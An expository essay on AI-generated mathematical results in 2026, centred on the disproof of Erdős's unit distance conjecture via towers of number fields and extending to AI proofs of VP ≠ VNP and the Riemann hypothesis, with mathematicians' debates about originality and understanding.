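An average over thousands of ideas is a poor guide to the best idea an AI system can have, so one has to look at single results. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry that most experts had believed for decades. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) then published a simplified proof, only a few pages long, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Each of the nine mathematicians also wrote a commentary, and they differ on how original the argument is.

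OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specially for mathematics. It gave the model this problem as part of a collection of problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to improve the write-up.

### The problem

Suppose you put *n* points on a flat sheet. How many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. When Erdős posed the problem in 1946, he found a better arrangement with about

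$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *c* is a constant. As *n* grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the exponent would always fall back towards 1. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the exponent can't exceed 4/3. Nobody had improved on either exponent since.

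A disproof had seemed unlikely. Mathematicians had shown that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Noga Alon writes that probably everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, put it on a list of the top ten in April 2026. He expected AI to make progress on some of them eventually, but not within a month.

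### Erdős's grid

Erdős's arrangement is a square grid at a carefully chosen scale. If two grid points are *a* steps apart in one direction and *b* in the other, the square of their distance is *a*² + *b*². Since 5 = 1² + 2², there are 8 moves of length √5 from any point, counting both orders and all signs. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16 moves of length √65. For 1,105 there are 32. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √1,105, every point far enough from the edge has 32 neighbours at distance exactly 1.

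The number of moves doubles because 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 has one more prime factor than 65 = 5 × 13. Mathematicians treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes, including 5, 13 and 17, split into two mirror-image factors in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Multiplying one factor from each of the three pairs gives a move of squared length 1,105. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose the factors, and each product can point in four directions, which gives 32 moves.

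Each extra prime doubles the number of moves, but it also multiplies the number of points the grid needs by roughly the size of that prime. The primes that split in this way are 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on. If *n* is the product of the primes used, the first three give 8 choices, or about *n*<sup>0.30</sup>, and the first ten give 1,024 choices, or only about *n*<sup>0.20</sup>. The exponent keeps falling because each new prime is larger than the last.

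### Letting the number system grow

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, explains the old and new arrangements with one rough formula. If the primes are all of about size *T*, the number of unit distances is about

$$n^{1 + \log 2/\log T}$$

Erdős needed more primes to reach larger values of *n*, which increased *T* and lowered the exponent. To keep the exponent above 1, one has to increase *n* without changing the set of primes.

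The AI did this by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields. The degree of a number field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because *a* + *bi* takes two fractions, *a* and *b*. Adding √3 gives numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, so the degree is 4. In a field of degree *D*, an ordinary prime can split into as many as *D* factors, or *D*/2 mirror-image pairs. With *t* primes there are then 2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> ways to choose one factor from each pair, and the arrangement needs about *T*<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> points. When the number of choices is written as a power of the number of points, the degree cancels and the exponent still depends only on *T*. The primes can therefore stay fixed while the degree grows without limit, which gives ever larger arrangements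 with the same exponent.

These numbers are still complex numbers, so each one marks a point in the plane. The arrangement is in effect a many-dimensional grid projected onto the plane.

Two things can go wrong. The first is that whole numbers in larger systems may factor in more than one way. In the system that contains √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). As a result, some choices of factors don't multiply out to an actual number. But the choices fall into a limited number of classes, and combining two choices from the same class gives a number of length exactly 1. If there are far more choices than classes, some class must contain many of them.

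The second problem is that the number of classes can grow along with the degree. This number depends on the discriminant, which measures how thinly the system's whole numbers are spread out. In many families of number systems, the discriminant grows so fast that it cancels the gain. The AI therefore used a tower, an endless sequence of number systems, each containing the one before, where the discriminant grows slowly enough to preserve the gain and the chosen primes split completely at every level.

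Alon and colleagues' simplified version needs only one splitting prime, 101, and a tower whose discriminants involve only the primes from 2 to 17. The product of those seven primes is *r* = 510,510. At a level of degree 2*f*, the prime 101 splits into *f* mirror-image pairs. Using each factor up to *k* times gives (*k* + 1)<sup>*f*</sup> choices, and there are at most *r*<sup>2*f*</sup> classes. The number of moves of length 1 is therefore at least

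$$\left(\frac{k+1}{r^2}\right)^{f}$$

If *k* is larger than *r*², this number grows exponentially up the tower. Alon and colleagues took *k* to be about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> to outweigh the other losses in the argument.

### How large the gain is

The original proof showed that the exponent stays above 1 by some fixed amount, but did not calculate it. Any fixed amount above zero is enough to refute the conjecture. In the simplified proof it is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, *n* would need about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits before *n* raised to that power reached 2. The amount is so small because Alon and colleagues wanted a simple proof and didn't try to make it efficient.

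Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014. With that exponent, the gain reaches a factor of 2 when *n* has only about 22 digits. Contributors to online mathematics forums, some working with ChatGPT, raised the exponent further within five days of the announcement. The page *Erdős unit distance exponent* records their progress.

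| Result | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid (1946) | falls towards 1 |
| Original AI proof | above 1 by an uncalculated amount |
| Simplified proof | 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup> |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Forum contributors | 1.0358 |
| Most that this method could give, according to Sawin | about 1.243 |
| Most that any arrangement could give (1984) | 1.333 |

Specialists could see at once that the AI had made progress, and they carried on from where it had stopped, as problem solvers do in Hong and Page's model. They also simplified its argument. Sawin noticed that one splitting prime was enough where the AI had used many, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower.

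### Which parts were new

Most of the components had appeared in print, as Alon and colleagues document.

| Component | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Finding unit distances by splitting primes | Erdős, using the Gaussian integers |
| Sorting choices into classes to find a match | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different problem about number fields |
| Endless towers with slowly growing discriminants | Golod and Shafarevich |
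| Towers in which chosen primes always split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| High-dimensional grids made from such towers | Lenstra, for error-correcting codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman, for packing spheres |

The new step was to let the degree of the number field go to infinity in a problem about the plane. Researchers who study codes and sphere packing already work in many dimensions, so they would naturally try a grid from a high-degree number field. But nothing in the statement of the unit distance problem suggests using a thousand dimensions. Arul Shankar breaks the step into two changes of perspective. The first, fixing a prime and varying the number field, is common in some areas of number theory. The second, varying the field along a tower of growing degree, is much less common.

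The proof is therefore a recombination of known ideas with a new choice of what to hold fixed. That is still very different from finding an existing solution, as GPT-5 had done earlier. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. His website had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's search was still useful, since nobody had connected those papers with the list.

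There was very probably no earlier, overlooked disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The problem was famous, and the nine mathematicians, several of them specialists in the relevant number theory, traced the proof's ingredients in detail and found no one who had combined them before.

Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the AI's write-up did not properly cite this earlier work. When human authors leave out such references, she says, readers assume they didn't know the work and had the ideas independently. Readers can't assume that of a model that is "familiar" with nearly everything in print. Wang thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's papers. A reader who didn't know those papers would have thought the proof more original than it was, as reviewers did with some of the AI proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined.

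### Why nobody had found it

If the ingredients were available, one would like to know why mathematicians missed the combination for so long. Bloom suggests that a person would have had to meet four conditions at once:

- They were spending a lot of time on the problem.
- They were seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said that he believed it.
- They thought it worthwhile to explore other number systems at length.
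- They knew enough about towers of number fields to see that existing theory would supply the right one.

Even if one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The conditions are probably not independent, and someone who meets the first is less likely to meet the last, because people who work on discrete geometry seldom know much about such towers. Bloom says the AI met all four, and attributes its success to patience and wide technical knowledge.

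Sawin explains in his commentary why the third condition was so demanding. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose a larger number system, keep it fixed, and take more and more of its points. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system one chooses. Somebody who tried systems of degree 4, then 6, then 8 would see no improvement and reasonably conclude that the choice of system didn't matter. The gain appears only when one fixes the size of the region and lets the degree grow. A solver in Hong and Page's model, who moves only when the next solution is better, would have got stuck there too.

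The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "very scary" because such arguments take a long time, often fail, and are hard to keep an intuition for. Whoever attempts one has to choose how large the primes and the region should be and how much the primes should split, and each choice affects the others. Tsimerman suggests that AI may have an advantage here because it can work for longer in difficult territory "without getting overwhelmed".

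Daniel Litt offers two explanations for why easy-looking solutions to famous problems sometimes go unnoticed. People may have settled on the wrong answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field that few of them know. He thinks both should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because they suggest that specialization has caused the field to miss some good work. He also notes that a mathematician chooses a few questions and studies them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results so far have come from working through whole lists of problems.

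The model clearly had one advantage of human outsiders, which is knowledge from other fields. More surprisingly, it also seems to have been free of the field's belief that the conjecture was true. Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample, though a system trained on a field's literature might be expected to share its assumptions. In one passage, the model speculates that extremely complicated number systems might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar attributes this approach to some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a tendency to attempt constructions. A model that simply prefers constructions would waste effort on problems where the conjecture is true, so a single success can't show whether the model had good judgement or a habit that happened to suit this problem.

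Shankar calls the proof extremely ingenious but also very "human", meaning that a mathematician might have thought of such an argument. Krenn's gravitational-wave detectors, by contrast, worked in theory for reasons their discoverers couldn't explain. Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, says he soon convinced himself that it was correct.

Wood believes that if somebody had assembled experts like the nine a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and they had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the AI's proof, they would have found one. She adds that without the AI's proof nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Her first claim can't be tested, and Tsimerman's attempt counts somewhat against it, though he worked on the problem only briefly. Wood's imagined team would also start out knowing that the conjecture is false and that the team should include number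 theorists, which the people who had worked on the problem since 1946 did not know. Her argument is more convincing as a claim about attention, that mathematics may contain many results the right group could find in weeks if anyone knew which group to assemble.

She also notes that a published success leaves out the times an AI system wrongly claimed a proof. OpenAI chose this result from its attempts at a collection of problems. The result is good evidence that a model can produce an idea of this quality, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

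### Counting the hints

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, proposes a way to say how hard the discovery was. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints that would be just enough for the expert to reconstruct the proof. The shorter the shortest such series, the easier the proof. If the hints come to *k* bits of information, and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

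The measure includes the first term because an expert without the hints could try every possible series of that length. Gowers stresses that the measure is informal and needs further corrections.

Gowers suggests that the first hint for the unit distance proof could be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalize the best known construction. He thinks an expert given both would soon have the idea of replacing the Gaussian integers with a larger number system. Sawin supplied a third hint, which is to let the degree of the number system grow while keeping the primes small. Even with that hint, the rest might not have been a routine exercise. But an expert could have found much of it in the literature, so Gowers thinks the whole series of hints is fairly short.

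Gowers adjusts for how surprising each hint is. In principle "look for a counterexample" is worth one bit, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. But he had thought a little about the problem without considering that the conjecture might be false. If experts had given the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would have been worth about 4.3 bits.

By the same formula, a system that makes a thousand attempts can do without about ten bits of hints, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Doing without thirty bits would take about a billion attempts. Running many copies of a model is therefore a good substitute for a few short hints but a very poor one for a long series. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture of Erdős's, because the proof involved several surprising ideas with no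 obvious connection to the problem.

This is why Gowers was relieved to learn that the AI had found a disproof. He had misheard the news and spent an evening believing that it had proved the conjecture, which seemed to require a major new idea. He could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, although he doesn't say this is what happened. He still calls the result a milestone and says he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He also doesn't expect AI to stay limited to proofs that need few hints.

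A later construction supports the view that OpenAI's was not very far from Erdős's grid. Tao describes this construction, which was found with the help of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, needs less number theory, and lets the primes and the degree grow together. It beats Erdős's bound, with an exponent of 1 + *c*/log log log *n*, but does not disprove the conjecture. Tao can easily imagine that somebody could have found it first and others then refined it into OpenAI's. But an intermediate construction like this is easier to find once the final one is known, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

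### What people built on it

If the proof opened a research direction, other researchers should be able to use its method on other questions. The first test, on the sum-product conjecture, came within days.

Any finite set of numbers gives a set of sums and a set of products, formed by adding or multiplying two members, which may be the same. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have only 19 different products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that at least one of the two sets must be nearly as large as possible.

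In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture for real numbers, though it may still hold for ordinary whole numbers. They combined an evenly spread block of whole numbers from a high-degree number field with a large set of units, which are whole numbers in the field whose reciprocals are also whole. The only ordinary units are 1 and −1, but a high-degree number field has a great many. Multiplying units gives more units, which keeps down the number of different products.

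Bloom and colleagues say that the unit distance result inspired them to "revisit" the possibility of using high-degree number fields, which implies that people had considered it before. The AI's proof showed them that the idea could work, which Sawin's discouraging calculation had hidden. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were almost entirely human. Their construction needed much less number theory than the AI's.

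The sum-product result also allowed a rough test of how many hints a model needs. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) gave the model the theorem and asked it to find its own proof, with web search turned off. OpenAI had released the model in April, so it could not have learned the method from either disproof. The model produced correct proofs in seven of eight attempts, and in the eighth it pointed out the gap in its own argument. However, it knew from the theorem that the conjecture was false, which is Gowers's first hint. Huang notes that running separate attempts at a proof and a disproof would remove the need for this hint, at about twice the cost.

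All seven proofs start from a sequence of number fields of growing degree with small discriminants. Five use units, with different methods of handling the awkward cases. The other two avoid units by taking every integer of the number field that falls in a specially shaped region, and Huang says that these two differ substantially from all the public proofs. The copies of one model therefore used the same central idea but carried it out differently. They may have shared a starting point because the problem has only one good one, or because the model tends to find that one.

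Researchers have since applied the method more widely. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) dealt with related conjectures in June. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) began in July as an attempt to use high-degree number fields to improve a bound in another geometric problem from about *n*<sup>−0.81</sup> to *n*<sup>−0.8</sup>. GPT-5.6 Pro contributed what the author calls the decisive new idea, which improved the exponent to −2/3, the best possible. *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (2026) used the same kind of number field in August, and *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (2026) worked out further consequences of the constructions in September. By November the method had reached harmonic analysis, the study of how functions break down into waves, in *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026). Tao reports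 that the technique is now called "vertical amplification", to distinguish it from Erdős's approach of adding more primes.

Six months of results in several areas is good evidence that the proof opened a research direction, though OpenAI's publicity must have attracted some of the interest. So far the direction consists of one powerful technique for building examples. Bloom regrets that the proof offers no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have provided. Sawin found that the technique is also too weak for two close relatives of the problem, the fewest distinct distances among *n* points in the plane and the most unit distances in three dimensions. In both cases, each prime *p* improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/*p*, instead of doubling it, which is too little to overcome the discriminant.

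## Later AI proofs of 2026 and the ideas in them

The unit distance proof took only a few pages to explain. Between September and early December 2026, AI systems settled several far more famous problems, and specialists are still working through many of the arguments.

| Announced | Question | Answer | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes: can a smooth fluid flow break down in finite time? | Yes (OpenAI) | Disputed |
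| October 6 | Unique games: is it intractable to solve certain puzzles even very roughly? | Yes (OpenAI) | Little; most results in the same release came from one prompt |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis: do the prime numbers stay close to their expected pattern? | Yes (Claude) | A mathematician guided the work |
| November 23 | VP versus VNP: is one simple-looking sum hard to compute? | Yes (Claude, then OpenAI) | Staff helped with Claude's presentation |
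| December 4 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture: is there only one smooth version of the four-dimensional sphere? | No (OpenAI) | An internal model found the disproof |

The unique games result was part of a mass release by OpenAI. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counts 712 papers in the release in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to the newsletter writer Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Calculating a success rate from the 377 results would require knowing how many problems the model failed to solve.

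In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede report a heated dispute over how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. Its ideas are also hard to assess because OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, according to a paper by the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres describes. The Lean proof settles the question, but its argument differs from the one a specialist would study in the written proof.

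The Poincaré disproof is too recent for specialists to have said much about its ideas. It means there is at least one "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

### VP versus VNP

Experts have explained the ideas behind VP ≠ VNP better than those behind most of the other proofs. The problem concerns two sums formed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids work the same way, with one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column.

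A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only thousands of steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists using only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

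Claude's proof shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid needs at least about

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

steps, where *c* is a constant. The power of *n* keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power. It grows very slowly, though. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring *c*, the power reaches 10 only when *n* is 2<sup>1000</sup>. OpenAI's proof, published about four hours later, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, so the true difficulty may be far greater than either proof shows.

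In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow outlines Claude's argument. It starts by splitting the problem into two cases, using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Volker Strassen developed to study how fast one can multiply matrices. A rank argument handles one of the cases. Such arguments typically turn a formula into a matrix and show that a short computation could not produce a matrix with so many independent rows.

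Diagonalization handles the other case. Georg Cantor used it in the 19th century to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on cannot be on the list. Complexity theorists use the same technique to build a problem that every fast method gets wrong on at least one input.

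The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both companies' proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He thinks diagonalization explains how the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, which rules out a large class of arguments if certain kinds of cryptography are secure.

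So the new part was the way of joining old tools, as with the unit distance proof. Specialists had not tried this approach. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had founded geometric complexity theory, a research programme that attacked this question with algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. Neither AI proof uses it, and Fortnow doesn't say what that means for the programme's future.

The two proofs also bear on homogeneity. They share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. If the companies worked independently, which the short interval between the announcements makes likely, then two models from different developers used much the same strategy. This may be because no other strategy works, or because such models tend to find this one. The seven proofs in Huang's sum-product experiment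 leave the same question open.

### Surprising answers and surprising arguments

Complexity theorists expected VP ≠ VNP, so any surprise lies in the argument. In October, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used for years as a working assumption. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

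P ≠ NP, the better-known relative of Valiant's conjecture, is the claim that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. These are small shifts in one person's opinion on a related question, but the refutation, like the unit distance disproof, is good evidence that AI systems can reject an assumption that pervades the papers they learned from. Bao and colleagues' finding that models seldom predict the absence of an expected effect may not apply to problems where a computer can check the answer.

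Specialists took weeks to study OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that fixing one determines the other. Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, roughly, that no fast method can tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from those in which at most 1% can.

Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent nearly all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof. Her husband, Aaronson, wrote on October 30 that she had studied it closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others.

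In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) says that in January he expected the unique games proof to take another 10 to 20 years. He writes that most of the papers in OpenAI's release were hard to read even for experts, and that Fortnow got a clearer version of the unique games paper from Claude. He also jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas", unlike most mathematicians, though in fact most mathematicians do the same.

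One result from outside the AI companies includes an unusually clear statement of who had the ideas. On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem. They say GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual input, and that they then checked and simplified the work. The result is valuable for its ideas, since the best earlier method was so close to this speed that the gain hardly matters in practice.

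Some of these proofs are short. Scientific American reports that one, of a 1970s conjecture about graphs (networks of dots and lines), surprised Noga Alon by its brevity. A short proof of a well-studied conjecture suggests that specialists already had the tools to prove it but had been trying the wrong approaches.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof is long, and it is much harder to say what is new in it. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates the number of primes up to any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error for numbers up to *X* never grows much faster than the square root of *X*, which for a trillion is a million.

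On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a short statement. He thought the written version, at more than 250,000 pages, was unfit to post. The Lean community confirmed the proof within a day.

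#### The idea behind it

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who dealt with a simpler relative of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation. Suppose there are *N* solutions, and one can build a polynomial of degree *D* that has each of them as a root *m* times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counting repeats, so

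$$mN \le D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

The bound gets tighter as the multiplicity of each root, the number of times it repeats, increases. Derivatives can be used to detect repeated roots, because a polynomial and its derivative are both zero at a repeated root. For example, (*x* − 3)² and its derivative 2(*x* − 3) are both zero at 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians could not apply Stepanov's method directly to the primes.

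The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in the chain serves the same purpose as one more repetition of a root. Alpöge says that Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, and that this one line will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The chains of lifts produce a family of functions. The rest of the proof estimates, in two ways, the volume that this family spans, adjusted for how close the functions are to having whole-number coefficients. The first estimate shows that the family contains enough small functions to nearly fill the space, so the volume can't be too large. The second shows that it can't be too small either, for much the same reason that a nonzero whole number can't be closer to zero than 1. The largest term appears in both estimates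 and cancels, leaving a limit on the error in counting primes.

Lengthening the chain helps in proportion to the number of lifts *m*, but it also adds a term that grows with *m*². A toy version shows how this can produce a square root. Suppose the two estimates together implied that *m* times the error is at most *X* + *m*². The error is then at most *X*/*m* + *m*. If *X* is a million, a chain of 10 lifts limits the error to about 100,000, and so does a chain of 100,000 lifts. The limit is lowest, at 2,000, for a chain of 1,000 lifts, which is the square root of a million.

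#### Who had which idea

Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a toy setting, one of them already new and surprising, and found the right situation in which to apply them. Claude then took over in areas where he has little expertise. He describes some parts by paraphrasing Claude's summary, and warns that the paraphrase may make no sense. His account is the best evidence of who did what, but he works for the company that makes Claude and couldn't judge all of Claude's work himself.

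OpenAI's model may have contributed as well. Alpöge recognized one of OpenAI's published arguments as "Stepanov without multiplicity". The first entry in his timeline, a determinant in the style of Stepanov, is dated October 6, the day of OpenAI's mass release. If OpenAI's argument led to his determinant, the work passed from an AI system to a person to another AI system, a three-way version of the relay in Hong and Page's model.

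#### What the later accounts reveal

Other people soon produced shorter, more readable versions. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the Lean code with Claude. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide to the simplest case, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a readable account.

| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17 million lines |
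| Sernau and colleagues' Lean proof, readable edition | 300,000 lines |
| Sernau and colleagues' Lean proof, compact edition | 76,000 lines |
| Claude's first written draft | over 250,000 pages |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages |

Sernau's compact edition appeared after five days and is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Most of the original's length was therefore not essential to the argument, as Alpöge had predicted.

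None of the written accounts is a complete proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that his guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The blogger McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Claude drafted Adriazola's account under his direction. AI systems are therefore also doing much of the explaining. People have understood the strategy but not yet the details.

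Specialists' first impression is that the argument recombines existing ideas on an enormous scale. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw most of the number theory of the last 50 years in it. On a first look, Terence Tao found that it draws on much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. A person would need decades to learn all of this, so the AI's breadth of reading probably helped a great deal.

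Combining known ideas can produce a new one, and using theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity looks like an example. It connects two things that number theorists already knew, much as the unit distance proof connected the plane to towers of number fields. Alpöge thinks the proof shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that a real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the proof points to a theory that nobody has written yet.

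### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

De Toffoli and Duede argue that it isn't worth much. They say proof is special because anyone with enough training can in principle check it for themselves, while scientists usually have to trust other people's evidence. For most of history this worked because proofs contained ideas that one person could grasp and pass on to another.

Ordinary proofs surprisingly produce certainty despite being full of gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation is that one could always expand them into formal proofs with every step spelled out, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. But a computer can check a formal proof that no person understands, and AI systems now produce many of these. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that mathematicians should rethink what they want, and reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share, follow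 and learn from.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had taken this position a year before the result. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) quotes him on a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis: "I just don't care that that exists." Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, told Fortune (2026) in July that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could reproduce the result from the idea. After the Riemann proof, he said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

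Cutts objects that nobody has to read the code to know it is right. She calculates that reading all 17 million lines would take more than 13 working years. Instead, a relatively simple program called the kernel checks every step, and people can read the kernel. Mathematicians who accept the result therefore trust a short program and the computers that run it. This gives them less than following the argument would, but much more than taking somebody's word for it.

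The two sides mostly disagree about what a proof is for. The Riemann proof succeeds as evidence that the hypothesis is true. It also turns hundreds of results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" into theorems, as the mathematician Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But its Lean code has so far supplied only a few ideas. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger as a claim about proofs as a source of ideas, which is also the purpose that matters for novelty, since an idea that nobody has grasped can't change how people think.

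#### Understanding may come later

Readers have also struggled to understand human proofs, even ones they had checked. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow checked every step of an early manuscript by Håstad, but he couldn't explain the intuition when his adviser asked for it. He only really understood the result years later, after writing a different proof of it with Sophie Laplante. He also cites the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof, and Irit Dinur later found a much better one.

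The precedents are encouraging but not exact, because Håstad presumably understood his own lemma, whereas no one yet understands the whole Riemann proof. Many people want to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

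AI systems may not have to wait for this. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom extended the method to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, although its result still depends on three published theorems. This suggests that a proof can open a research direction before anyone fully understands the proof, at least for researchers with their own AI systems. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that more such theorems only add to what people don't understand.

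#### Rewarding explanation

Tao gave a lecture on these problems, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, before the Riemann proof. McBurnett quotes its main proposal, that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion". By this Tao means explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and above all finding each theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". He expects proofs to become abundant, and thinks journals and prizes will have to change because mathematicians designed them for a time when proofs were scarce.

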